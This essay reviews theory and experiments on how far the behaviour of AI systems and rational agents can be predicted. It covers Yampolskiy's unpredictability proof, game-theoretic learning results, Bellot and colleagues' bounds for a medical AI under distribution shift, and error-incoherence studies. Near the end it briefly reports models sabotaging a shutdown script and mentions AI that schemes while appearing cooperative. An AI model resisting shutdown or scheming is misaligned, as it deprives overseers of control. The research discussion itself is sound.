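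A public forecast can still be right if people's reaction varies gradually with the number announced. Scriven discusses a result by the economist Herbert Simon, who showed that pollsters can sometimes allow for the effect of their own announcement. Suppose a candidate's share of the vote, in percent, is 66 − 0.2p when the poll announces p. If the poll announces 55, the candidate gets 66 − 11 = 55. Scriven replied that the reaction may jump at the point where the forecast winner changes. If the candidate gets 45% whenever the poll forecasts victory and 55% whenever it doesn't, no announcement can be correct.

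Ismael notes that such effects hardly matter for forecasts of tides but are very disruptive in elections and stock markets. The paradox doesn't affect a developer who tests a model without showing it the forecast, but it might affect a firm that publishes what its trading program will do next, if the program or its competitors read the announcement.

Ismael also explains why a deterministic world need not contain a perfect predictor. The past fixes a future event only if the total state of the world is included, and nobody inside the world can know that they have collected all of it. Some influences on tomorrow's events may be so far away that light from them has not reached the observer today. In this sense every observer has incomplete information, whether or not the system being predicted learns.

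### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy offers a proof about intelligence itself. He calls an intelligent system unpredictable if nobody can "precisely and consistently" forecast the particular steps it will choose, even knowing its final goals. His proof for a superintelligence is as follows.

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
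3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, which is a contradiction.
5. Therefore no person can accurately predict its decisions.

A player weaker than the best chess program cannot predict its move in every position from their own understanding alone. Anyone who could do this could play the same moves and be as strong as the program.

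But an observer who has help can predict an agent without being as smart as the agent. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess can predict a chess program's next move perfectly by running a second copy from the same state and with the same settings. Other tools can work too. An accountant with a spreadsheet can predict what a much faster accounting program will output. Yampolskiy could reply that the copy or the spreadsheet is doing the predicting, not the person. The proof would then hold only for people without computers, and developers and regulators have computers. The main difficulty with using a copy of a superintelligence is running it safely, which the proof does not address.

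When a chess program's king is in check and it has only one legal move, even a beginner can predict what it will play. Predicting some decisions does not make anyone as smart as the system, so the proof shows at most that an unaided person cannot predict all of them. Yampolskiy's words "precisely and consistently" allow for this, and he grants that statistical predictions can still be better than chance.

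Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows with the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. This is doubtful, because in a game position with exactly one good move, a strong player's choice is easier to predict than a beginner's. Yampolskiy himself cites the point that a system less capable than a person may be unpredictable because it searches among options that people find hard to think about.

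Two years later Yampolskiy was more guarded. In the survey's table of theorems, Brcic and Yampolskiy mark this one as proved, with the reservation "definition of superhuman?". They say the proof relies on an unstated definition and does not rule out predictions that are imperfect but good enough. They class the theorem, along with results about rational opponents whose payoffs are hidden, as a limit on what anyone can infer from finite experience.

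An unpredictable program can still be guaranteed never to do certain things. Nobody can foresee all the moves of a chess program, but if its code allows only legal moves, it will never make an illegal one. The 2019 paper's conclusion that AI can never be completely safe therefore does not follow from unpredictability. Brcic and Yampolskiy give a better reason to doubt perfect guarantees, which is that AI acts in a physical world whose basic laws we don't fully know. They add that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, but leave open how high a probability would be enough.

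### Unpredictable moves and predictable outcomes

A milder view goes back to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In a 1993 paper that Yampolskiy quotes, Vinge wrote that authors trying to write realistically about the future had hit "an opaque wall", because they could not work out what minds greater than their own would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI safety, accepted that such a mind's actions are hard to foresee but argued in 2008 that their outcomes may be predictable. Arbital, an online reference site, later used the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the state of mind in which we become less confident about a program's exact actions, but more confident about where they will lead, as the program becomes more intelligent.

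The developers of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make, but they could correctly predict that it would try to win. A program that chose legal moves at random would be just as hard to forecast move by move, yet we would expect it to lose. A skilled player's moves are therefore unpredictable in a different way from dice rolls, because knowing the player's goal lets us predict a good deal about the result. Muehlhauser relied on the same idea in his argument to Wang about Super Mario Bros.

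The forecast of a win also depends on the opponent. Deep Blue would almost certainly beat a human amateur, but if it played an equally strong program, an observer could predict neither the moves nor the winner. The observer may also be mistaken about the system's goal, as with Composer.

When a system acts outside a game, how it reaches a goal may matter as much as whether it reaches it. Yampolskiy argues that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. A chess program can win only by moving pieces on a board, so its owner need not care which moves it finds. But someone who asks an AI agent to raise a company's profits by 10% would care whether it cut waste or defrauded customers, even if they were certain it would succeed.

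Designers can try to deal with this by limiting the available routes. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff argue that although we cannot predict a smarter agent's exact actions, we may be able to predict the consequences of running it by inspecting its design. Anyone who builds such an agent, including an AI that builds its successor, has to approve the design without knowing those actions. The physicist Michael Nielsen adds that the laws of physics let us exclude some possibilities however clever the agent is. Arbital's example is that no agent should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions, because we know the rules of chemistry very precisely. We know far less about human psychology, and people keep discovering surprising ways to exploit it, so an observer can be less confident about what a smarter agent cannot persuade someone to do.

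## Proofs about agents whose knowledge the observer cannot see

An observer who has a program and its inputs can, given enough time, work out what it will do, but more often an observer sees only an agent's behavior and has to guess what it wants or believes. In 2001 a statistician and an economist proved that even perfectly rational players who see only each other's behavior may never learn to predict each other. A 2025 proof from Google DeepMind establishes how much an AI system's past choices reveal about its choices in new conditions.

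### Two players with private tastes

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, start with the game of matching pennies. Players A and B each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same moment. A wins a dollar from B if the pennies match, and B wins a dollar from A if they differ. The game has one Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player could do better by changing only their own. In this equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability. Neither can predict the other's next move, but each knows its probability, which is all Foster and Young require of a forecaster.

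They then replace the dollar with prizes. If both pennies show heads, B buys A an ice cream. If both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A shows heads and B tails, A buys B a coke. If A shows tails and B heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Each player knows how much they like each prize and how much they mind paying for it, but doesn't know this about the other player. They play once a day. Suppose at first that neither thinks beyond the current day.

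For ten days B has alternated, starting with tails and ending with heads. A therefore expects tails on day 11 and, wanting a match, decides to play tails. But if B is a good forecaster too, she expects A to play tails and plays heads, so A's forecast fails because A acted on it. Whenever forecasts lead both players to pick a side for certain, the loser's forecast must have been wrong, because a correct one would have led that player to pick the other side.

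So both forecasts can be good only if at least one player is choosing at random. A rational player does that only when both sides are worth exactly the same to her. If B thinks that A will play heads with probability p, and u is the value she puts on an outcome, this requires

p·u(buy ice cream) + (1 − p)·u(eat chips) = p·u(drink coke) + (1 − p)·u(buy milk shake).

Suppose B values these four outcomes at −3, 2, 4 and −4, in that order. Heads and tails are then worth the same to her only if p is exactly 6/13, or about 0.4615. If she puts p at 0.46, heads is worth −0.30 to her and tails −0.32, so a perfectly rational player will choose heads every time.

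B's forecast could be exactly 6/13, but the probability of this is zero. She bases her forecast on the record of play, and ten rounds allow only 4¹⁰ different records, so she has at most about a million possible forecasts. Her tastes are real numbers drawn at random from a continuous range before the game begins, and they don't affect her forecast of A because they tell her nothing about his tastes. The probability that her tastes exactly fit one of finitely many forecasts is therefore zero. The same reasoning applies on every later day, so on any given day at least one player is forecasting badly.

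Here each player reveals their forecast by acting on it, so nobody has to announce it to the other player, as someone must with the box that flashes the opposite colour.

### The theorem for players who plan ahead

The economist J. S. Jordan had already used this kind of argument for short-sighted players, and Foster and Young extended it to players who care about the future. Their theorem starts from a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Every equilibrium of the game requires both players to use all their actions at random. Before play begins, each payoff changes once by a small random amount between −λ/2 and λ/2, which only the player who receives that payoff can see. The players are perfectly rational, may be patient or impatient, and learn about each other only from the actions they observe. If λ is small enough, for almost every draw of the payoffs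 it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play never settles near an equilibrium.

A player "learns to predict" if the mean squared error of their forecasts goes to zero:

(1/T) × Σ |pₜ − qₜ|² → 0 as T → ∞,

where the sum runs over rounds 1 to T, pₜ is the forecast for round t, and qₜ is the set of probabilities with which the opponent actually means to act. A player can pass this test despite some bad forecasts, provided they become rare. Failing it means that they don't become rare. The published abstract accordingly has forecasts going substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time". In an earlier draft, Foster and Young had written that this happens in almost every period, which is a stronger statement than the theorem makes.

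The proof shows that patient players cannot avoid the problem by falling into some predictable pattern of conditional moves. It begins by supposing that both players predict well for a long stretch.

1. Each can secure roughly zero by tossing a coin every round. Because the game is almost zero-sum and both forecast well, neither can expect much more than zero.
2. If one player's next move were nearly certain, the other would foresee it, win that round, and toss coins from then on. That would bring in noticeably more than zero, so neither player's move can be nearly certain.
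3. Both players must therefore randomise in every round of the stretch. To do so, a player has to be exactly indifferent between, for example, playing heads throughout and playing tails throughout.
4. Payoffs that chance draws from a continuous range almost never allow this.

The result is weaker for other kinds of games. If the random changes to the payoffs are normally distributed, there is some chance in any game with finitely many players and actions that some player never learns to predict, but that chance may be small.

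### Who can still predict these players

The theorem concerns forecasts by the players. Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may still find regular averages. When two players use fictitious play in matching pennies, each treats the other's past frequency of heads as the probability of heads next time and makes the best reply. The long-run frequencies then approach those of the equilibrium, even though the players need not learn to predict each other. The survey article *Belief Learning* adds that play can go through obvious cycles while its averages settle down. An outsider who noticed the cycle might well forecast the next move better than the players do.

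*Belief Learning* explains that a short-sighted player's own payoffs and the history of play determine each of its moves. The moves look random to an opponent who knows the player's rule but not its payoffs, and to an outsider who knows the payoffs but not the rule. An auditor who knew both could predict every move. The theorem is therefore a problem for a company trying to forecast a rival's pricing software, but not for a regulator who can inspect that software and the profits it is designed to pursue.

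The result also depends on perfect rationality. B has to prefer heads when its advantage is 0.02, and would have to even if it were a millionth. *Belief Learning* reports that if players accept nearly best choices, a version of fictitious play converges to approximate equilibrium in every zero-sum game, and forecasts based on past frequencies then become roughly right. Foster and Young later studied nearly rational players in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*. These players hold a hypothesis about the opponent, keep testing it against recent moves, and adopt a new one when it fails. People and programs are at best nearly rational, so we can conclude less about them from the 2001 theorem than its title suggests.

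### Players whose first guesses include the truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Their players start with beliefs about which strategies an opponent may be using and update them by Bayes' rule, which shifts probability towards the strategies that fit what has happened. Each player will eventually predict the other's play accurately if both players' beliefs give the opponent's true strategy some probability, however small, a condition game theorists call a "grain of truth".

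A small grain can be enough. Suppose A alternates heads and tails. B gives this strategy a probability of only 1%, and gives 99% to A tossing a fair coin. A fair coin would produce any particular ten results with probability 1/1,024. After ten alternating moves, B's probability for alternation is therefore

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/1,024) ≈ 0.91,

and after twenty it is above 0.999. But if she had given alternation no probability at all at the start, no amount of evidence would have raised it.

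But A is learning too. Once B exploits the alternation, a rational A will stop alternating, and what A does next depends on how A learns about B, who is learning about A. Foster and Young illustrate this with two short-sighted players who each assume that the other plays heads with a fixed but unknown probability. For almost any estimate of that probability, the best reply is to play one side for certain, and which side depends on the estimate. So neither player uses a fixed probability, and neither ever considers the strategy the other is actually using.

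Widening the range of beliefs doesn't necessarily help. Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) shows that in many repeated games, players whose beliefs are diverse in a particular sense will each choose a strategy that the other was certain would not occur. For instance, if both assume that the other remembers only the last k rounds, the best reply to that belief needs a memory longer than k. His *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003) generalises this result. It shows that in a large class of games, no beliefs let the players learn to predict every strategy in a set that is reasonably varied and contains a best reply to those beliefs. The post *fixed points in mortal population games*, on a forum for AI safety researchers, suggests that infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which an agent may hold only partial models, might avoid the problem.

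The two theorems are compatible because they allow the players different initial beliefs. If chance picks B's tastes from a finite list, A can give each possibility some probability. *Belief Learning* explains that if A learns to predict in this case, A's forecasts end up as good as if A had known B's tastes. If the tastes come from a continuous range, each exact set of tastes has probability zero. A learns more and more about B's tastes, but never enough to tell which side of a very fine balance they fall on. Software stores numbers to a finite number of digits, so strictly the finite case applies, but the list may be so long that learning would take impractically long.

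### Simple learners and chaos

Much cruder learners can be hard to forecast for a different reason. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated two players learning rock-paper-scissors by reinforcement, which means that a player uses a move more often when it does better than average. If xᵢ is the share of the time that a player uses move i, and the learning steps are very small, then

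rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (payoff of move i − the player's average payoff).

This equation has no random term, so the starting shares determine everything that follows. In a tie, one player gains an amount ε from the other. Sato and colleagues suggest applying this to two broadcasters competing for the same time slot. The audience prefers sport to news, news to drama and drama to sport. When both broadcasters show the same kind of programme, the one whose programmes people like better gains ε.

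When ties were worth nothing, the players' strategies cycled in regular patterns. With ε at 0.25, the outcome depended on the starting point. When one player started with 50% rock, 1% paper and 49% scissors, the learning was chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grew exponentially. It was regular when that player started with 50% rock, 4% paper and 46% scissors and the opponent started as before. Regular and chaotic starting points lie so close together that Sato and colleagues think it impossible to predict which behaviour will follow from an arbitrary start.

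Their measurements allow an estimate of how far ahead an observer could predict. In the chaotic case just described, a small error grows roughly as e^(0.049t), where t is time in the units of the equation. Someone who knew the starting shares to one part in a million would be wrong by about 0.1 after 235 units. Measuring the shares a thousand times more accurately would delay an error of that size only until about 376 units.

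Even so, the averages are easy to predict, since over time each player earns the same as in the Nash equilibrium, though with larger swings. A small change in the payoffs can also make the learners quite predictable. When a tie gave one player −0.1 and the other 0.05, play cycled from rock to paper to scissors, staying near each for steadily longer. Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, found that adding mistakes to the learning can sometimes suppress the chaos and lead the players to equilibrium. Neither the simplicity of a learning rule nor a single chaotic run is enough to show whether its results will be predictable.

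Sato and colleagues conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will always end up in equilibrium or chaos. If a player learned in a regular way, an opponent could extrapolate the pattern and exploit it. They don't prove this, and their own players are too simple to exploit such patterns. If they are right, competition would tend to eliminate learners whose next moves are easy to predict.

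### Predicting a medical AI from its record

A hospital that uses an AI system for medical advice can't see what the system believes. It may therefore be unable to predict what the system will do in new conditions, even though the system has no reason to outwit the hospital. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out what an observer can infer in this situation.

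The proofs assume that the AI has a world model, a picture of causes and effects that it uses to choose its actions, but they make no claim about what is physically inside the system. They also assume that the AI always takes the action with the highest average payoff according to this model, and that the model is "grounded", meaning that it gives the right probabilities for the effects of each action in the environment where people have observed the system. The observer has as much data about that environment as anyone could want and knows what the AI is trying to achieve, but can't see the world model. The AI then undergoes a distribution shift, which means that it now acts in conditions different from those in which people observed it.

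Bellot and colleagues call the AI weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action because that action would be inferior under every world model that fits the data. They call the AI strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all actions but one. The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two actions.

In their example, the AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Blood pressure, Z, is either 1 or 0. Patients come in five equally common types that nobody can tell apart. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which holds Z at 1. The table gives the outcomes in normal conditions, which both world models predict correctly, and the outcomes each model predicts for patients on the second drug.

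| Type | Normal Z | Recovers normally with treatment 0 / 1 | Z held at 1, first model: 0 / 1 | Z held at 1, second model: 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share recovering | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

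In normal conditions the AI will choose treatment 1, because it expects 0.6 from treatment 1 and 0.4 from treatment 0, and the observer can predict this. With Z held at 1, an AI with the first model expects 0.8 from treatment 1 and 0.2 from treatment 0, so it chooses treatment 1. An AI with the second model expects 0.4 from treatment 1 and 0.8 from treatment 0, so it chooses treatment 0. The two AIs have behaved identically so far, and the observer could not distinguish them using further data from normal conditions.

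### How far the record narrows things down

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule an action out. Let c be what the AI knows about the case in front of it, and let z be the value at which the shift fixes Z. For each action d, the observer works out three numbers from the cases in which the AI took it: q_d is the share that had both c and z, r_d is the share in which Z was not z, and y_d is the average payoff, between 0 and 1, when both c and z were present. Their Theorem 1 states that the AI is weakly predictable if and only if there are two actions d and d* for which

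y_d · q_d / (q_d + r_d)

is greater than

(y_d* · q_d* + r_d*) / (q_d* + r_d*).

The upper expression is the least the AI could expect from d under any world model that fits the data, and the lower one is the most it could expect from d*. If the worst case for d beats the best case for d*, the AI won't choose d*. If no pair of actions meets this condition, then any action the observer hopes to exclude is inferior under one world model that fits the data and not inferior under another, so a cleverer analysis of the same data would not help.

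Suppose the AI knows nothing else about the patient, and the payoff Y is 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. If P_d stands for a share of the cases recorded under action d, the condition shrinks to

P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) + P_d*(Z = z, Y = 0) − 1 > 0.

The left-hand side is the smallest possible advantage of d over d*. It is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8 for treatment 0 over treatment 1. Neither is above zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

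We can also get these numbers by counting patients. Types 1 and 4 already have Z = 1, so the second drug changes nothing for them. Both types recover with treatment 1, which is 0.4 of all patients, and one recovers with treatment 0, which is 0.2. For the remaining 0.6 of patients, nobody has observed what happens when Z is 1. In the world model least favourable to treatment 1, none of them recover with treatment 1 and all of them recover with treatment 0, so the advantage of treatment 1 is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. In the world model least favourable to treatment 0, all of them recover with treatment 1 and none with treatment 0, so the advantage is (0.4 + 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.8. The advantage of treatment 1 in the AI's world model therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8.

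By the same count, an observer can predict more when the new condition was common in the old data. Suppose that a share s of patients had Z = 1 all along and that, as in the example, all of them recover with treatment 1 and half recover with treatment 0. The smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 is then s − (s/2 + 1 − s), or 1.5s − 1. If s is above two thirds, this is positive, so the observer can be sure that the AI will choose treatment 1. In the example, s is only 0.4.

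Training the AI in several environments also tightens the bounds, provided it is grounded in each of them and the observer has the data. But if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will be different, the observer cannot rule out any action, whatever the data (Theorem 3). Knowing some results of the change may help a little. If the AI moves to older patients, 90% of whom have Z = 1, the lower bounds for patients with Z = 1 become −0.55 and −1, which still do not rule out any action.

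### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem makes generous assumptions about what the observer knows. An AI's world model may be slightly wrong even about normal conditions. When Bellot and colleagues allowed for an error of up to 0.1 in its probabilities, the bounds fell from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. The AI might also be pursuing a goal that is only close to recovery. If it counts at least 90% of real recoveries as successes, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the intended one, they fall to −1 and the record is useless. Predicting an agent from its goal, as Muehlhauser suggests, therefore requires a good estimate of that goal, and in new conditions it may also require knowing the agent's beliefs. Experiments are needed to determine whether real AI models act consistently enough to have a single world model.

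Even without any shift, an observer cannot infer some facts about an AI's intentions from its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair from the AI's perspective if the AI believes the outcome would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group, such as another sex or race. They prove that behaviour is always compatible with a fairness gap of zero, so behaviour alone cannot show that the AI "intends" to be unfair. Nor can it show that the AI intends to be fair, because the range of possible gaps is always 1 wide. A court would need other evidence to prove discriminatory intent, though it could still measure whether the AI's decisions left one group worse off.

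The strongest practical reply is that a hospital can give the AI invented patients who take the second drug and see which treatment it recommends, instead of inferring its choice from old records. Such testing is easy for one drug but harder for a system that will face conditions nobody has thought of, and Bellot and colleagues have in mind situations where comprehensive testing is impractical.

The theorem does not depend on learning during use, so it applies fully to a frozen model. Learning may help the observer. If the AI treats many patients with Z held at 1 and learns the true effects of both treatments, it becomes grounded in the new environment. An observer with the same data can then predict its choice again, whichever world model it started with. But the AI must try both treatments often enough. Suppose it starts with the first model but the second is true. It gives everyone treatment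 1, and 0.4 of them recover, more than the 0.2 it expects from treatment 0. Like the greedy learner that never returns to the better option, it might never try treatment 0 and find out that 0.8 would recover.

### Getting at the world model

Someone who could read the AI's world model would settle the medical example by working out which treatment the AI would choose when Z is 1. Bellot and colleagues assume that the AI has a world model, but many successful agents learn what to do without anyone building one into them.

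Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that sufficiently capable agents must have learned one anyway. They consider an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can see and reach, and fixed probabilities P that an action in one state leads to another. The agent receives goals that consist of up to n steps in sequence. It may be imperfect, but for every such goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of each P, with an error of at most

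√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is one half and δ is 0.1, an agent that can handle goals of 101 steps reveals P to within about 0.075. For goals of 10,001 steps, the error is at most 0.0075.

In this method, the observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways and sees which it chooses. For example, the agent might have a lever that sometimes opens a door. Before pressing it 100 times, the agent must commit to the door opening either more than 30 times or at most 30 times. If it chooses more than 30, it is acting as though the door opens more than about 30% of the time. The observer finds the probability by raising the number until the choice switches. Richens and colleagues tried a version of this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but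 the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error.

So an observer may be able to learn a good deal about an agent's world model without looking inside the system. But the observer must be able to set the agent's goals, which requires much more access than watching it work. The method also fails for agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities through its choices.

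A more serious limitation for predicting behaviour is that the method recovers how the environment really works, whereas the observer wants to know what the agent believes, including its mistaken beliefs. Richens and colleagues show that the same method recovers the agent's own model if one assumes instead that the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. But this already assumes that the agent has a model.

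Even an accurate model of this kind might not settle the medical example. The probabilities P describe what follows an action, but they generally don't determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. So an agent can be excellent at reaching new goals in a familiar environment without knowing what would happen if a drug fixed one of those variables. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changed environments must have learned the causes too. An observer could expect to find the answer in such an agent, but not necessarily in one that has only mastered many tasks in a single environment.

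An agent may know how its environment works but plan badly, so that its choices understate its knowledge. Researchers can sometimes find knowledge that questions miss by training a probe, a small program that reads facts about the world from a network's internal activity. However, a probe fits one system in one environment, and Richens and colleagues note that it may need retraining when the weights change. An observer who relies on probes to predict an adaptive system would have to keep checking that they still work.

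## Experiments on predicting what AI models will do

Most of the proofs about agents concern what an agent will choose. Researchers in a field called Predictable AI instead forecast only whether the output will be correct or safe, a task called validity prediction. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, which lays out the field's programme, gives the example of a robot that fails to deliver a parcel. On this view, explaining the failure afterwards matters less than knowing beforehand that the robot would fail, because someone could then have sent the parcel another way.

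The paper imagines six self-driving cars that are equally good on average but differ in what an observer must know to predict their failures. Car A's failures can be predicted from how winding the road is, and car B's from how foggy it is. Predicting the failures of cars C and D requires both facts. The failures of cars E and F follow a much more complicated pattern, if they follow one at all. Other things being equal, a buyer should prefer A or B, and might even accept slightly worse average performance to get failures that passengers can predict.

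### Predicting success from the question alone

An assessor is a program that predicts, from the text of a new question, whether an AI model will answer it correctly. Researchers give the model thousands of questions, record which ones it gets right, and train the assessor on the results. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) built 12 simple assessors for each of 41 language models, 492 pairs in all, using 11,383 difficult exam questions. The assessors had no access to the models' answers or internal activity.

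Most assessors did little better than guessing. The usual measure is the probability that an assessor gives a higher score to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best assessors reached about 0.7. People also barely beat chance when predicting GPT-4's successes.

Even a weak assessor may help someone who can refuse to use the model on risky questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore measured what share of the questions a user could keep while holding the model's error rate on them below a limit. They could not rank assessors by accuracy alone, because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. The best pairs of model and assessor did well with a limit of 20%, but this was not hard, because the best model was already right 75% of the time. The share fell drastically at a limit of 10%, and it was close to zero for every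 assessor at limits below 5%.

Strict limits on the error rate are hard to meet. Out of 1,000 questions, a model with 75% accuracy gets 250 wrong. A perfect assessor would have to reject 63 of these to bring the error rate on the remaining questions down to 20%, and 211 to bring it down to 5%. A real assessor also rejects many questions that the model would have answered correctly.

The assessors did even worse on a second collection of questions that was not in their training data, and different pairs performed best on each collection. A distribution shift can therefore reduce the accuracy of the assessor as well as that of the model it assesses.

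These results are stronger evidence against assessors that use little compute than against the general possibility of forecasting whether a model will succeed. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which small language models predicted the failures of larger ones on certain tasks well enough to nearly halve the errors, and they invite others to build assessors that use a model's internal activity. The 41 models they studied are also old now.

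### Steady mistakes and scattered ones

If a model makes the same mistake every time, an observer who has seen the mistake once can predict it. But if the model gets the same question right on one try and wrong on the next, the observer can only forecast how often it will go wrong. Error-incoherence is meant to measure how much of a model's error comes from this inconsistency.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 0. One model always answers 2. Another answers 2 half the time and −2 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4, which statisticians split into two parts:

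error = bias² + variance.

The bias is the distance from the model's average answer to the correct one, and the variance is the average squared distance of its answers from that average. The first model's average is 2, so its bias² is 4, and its variance is 0. The second model's average is 0, so its bias is 0, and its variance is 4. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

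In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this for Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety. Unless the researchers state otherwise, the models made at least 30 attempts at each question. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

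The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more their errors varied from one attempt to the next. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was clearly more incoherent, although its accuracy was about the same.

Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. They conclude that when advanced AI fails at hard tasks, the failure is more likely to resemble an industrial accident than the steady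 pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Objections to the measure

The finding on reasoning length may be due to the questions rather than the models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that for many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only a few of the possible answers, while a long one can support more. Answers reached through longer reasoning would then vary more, whichever model gave them. This is a fair objection to a claim about models, but an observer who sees a model reasoning for unusually long can still expect a less consistent answer.

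A second post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the share of error that comes from variance doesn't measure how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost completely "incoherent" even though it is almost never wrong. The post also objects that the paper rules out, by assumption, AI systems that scheme against people while appearing to cooperate. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would count as bias. This is correct by definition, but exam questions and software repairs give a model little reason to scheme, and Hägele and colleagues themselves warn that bias could come to dominate where developers have specified the goal badly.

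The most serious objection concerns model size. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show that on multiple-choice questions the formula sets the bias close to zero whenever the model's most common answer is correct. All of the remaining error then counts as variance. A model that gives the correct answer eight times out of nine scores 1, the maximum, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. Over a whole set of questions, error-incoherence is roughly

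(attempts that depart from the model's usual answer) / (attempts that miss the correct answer).

A stronger model can depart from its usual answer less often than a weaker one and still have higher error-incoherence, which is the number of those departures divided by the number of wrong answers. For example, two models might each attempt 100 questions ten times. The weaker model gives the same wrong answer every time on 40 questions and is wrong twice in ten attempts on 20 others. It departs from its usual answer 40 times and is wrong 440 times, so its error-incoherence is 0.09. The stronger model gives the same wrong answer every time on two questions and is wrong once in ten attempts on 20 others. It departs from its usual answer 20 times and is wrong 40 times, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. Both models always answer the remaining questions correctly.

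Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data with four simpler measures, such as how often two attempts at the same question disagree. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in each of three families, even on the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions. Larger models are therefore more consistent, although slips can make up a larger share of their few remaining errors.

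This flaw does not explain the finding on reasoning length. Models are right less often on the questions they reason about longest, which should, if anything, lower the score.

Inconsistent answers may also have innocent causes. Graham and colleagues mention an experiment in which several models sabotaged a script meant to shut them down. This behaviour, which looked like self-preservation, largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority over the task. The original prompt was ambiguous, and the models had interpreted it differently on different attempts. Likewise, a model with no preference between two options may pick different ones on different attempts.

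To exclude such cases, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions that have only one reasonable reading and either a clear answer or high stakes, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each question 20 times, and another AI model sorted the answers into groups that contradicted one another. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic took an average of 1.06 positions per question. An observer who has seen a few of these models' answers to a short, clear question can therefore usually predict the position of the next one, though not its wording. Graham and colleagues add that a good result on questions chosen in this way does not prove that a model is coherent in general.

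### One belief behind sixteen answers

Bellot and colleagues' proofs assume that an AI acts on a single picture of the world. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested a more modest version of this assumption, that one number can account for everything a model says and decides about a claim. They interpret this number as the model's degree of belief that the claim is true.

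The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the unknown fact was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it was whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf. In the third, it was which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average result. For every case, nine models responded to 16 prompts. Three of these asked how likely the fact was, and the other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

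Most of the decision prompts included a rule, which could be stated in three ways. The prompt could tell the model to act if the probability was above one third, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to consider a bet that wins two points or loses one. Anyone who wants the best average result should make the same decision in all three cases.

Let z be the belief that Smolin and Wilder infer, and t the threshold that the prompt implies. Leaving out a constant, their formula for these prompts is

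odds that the model acts = (odds of z / odds of t)^β.

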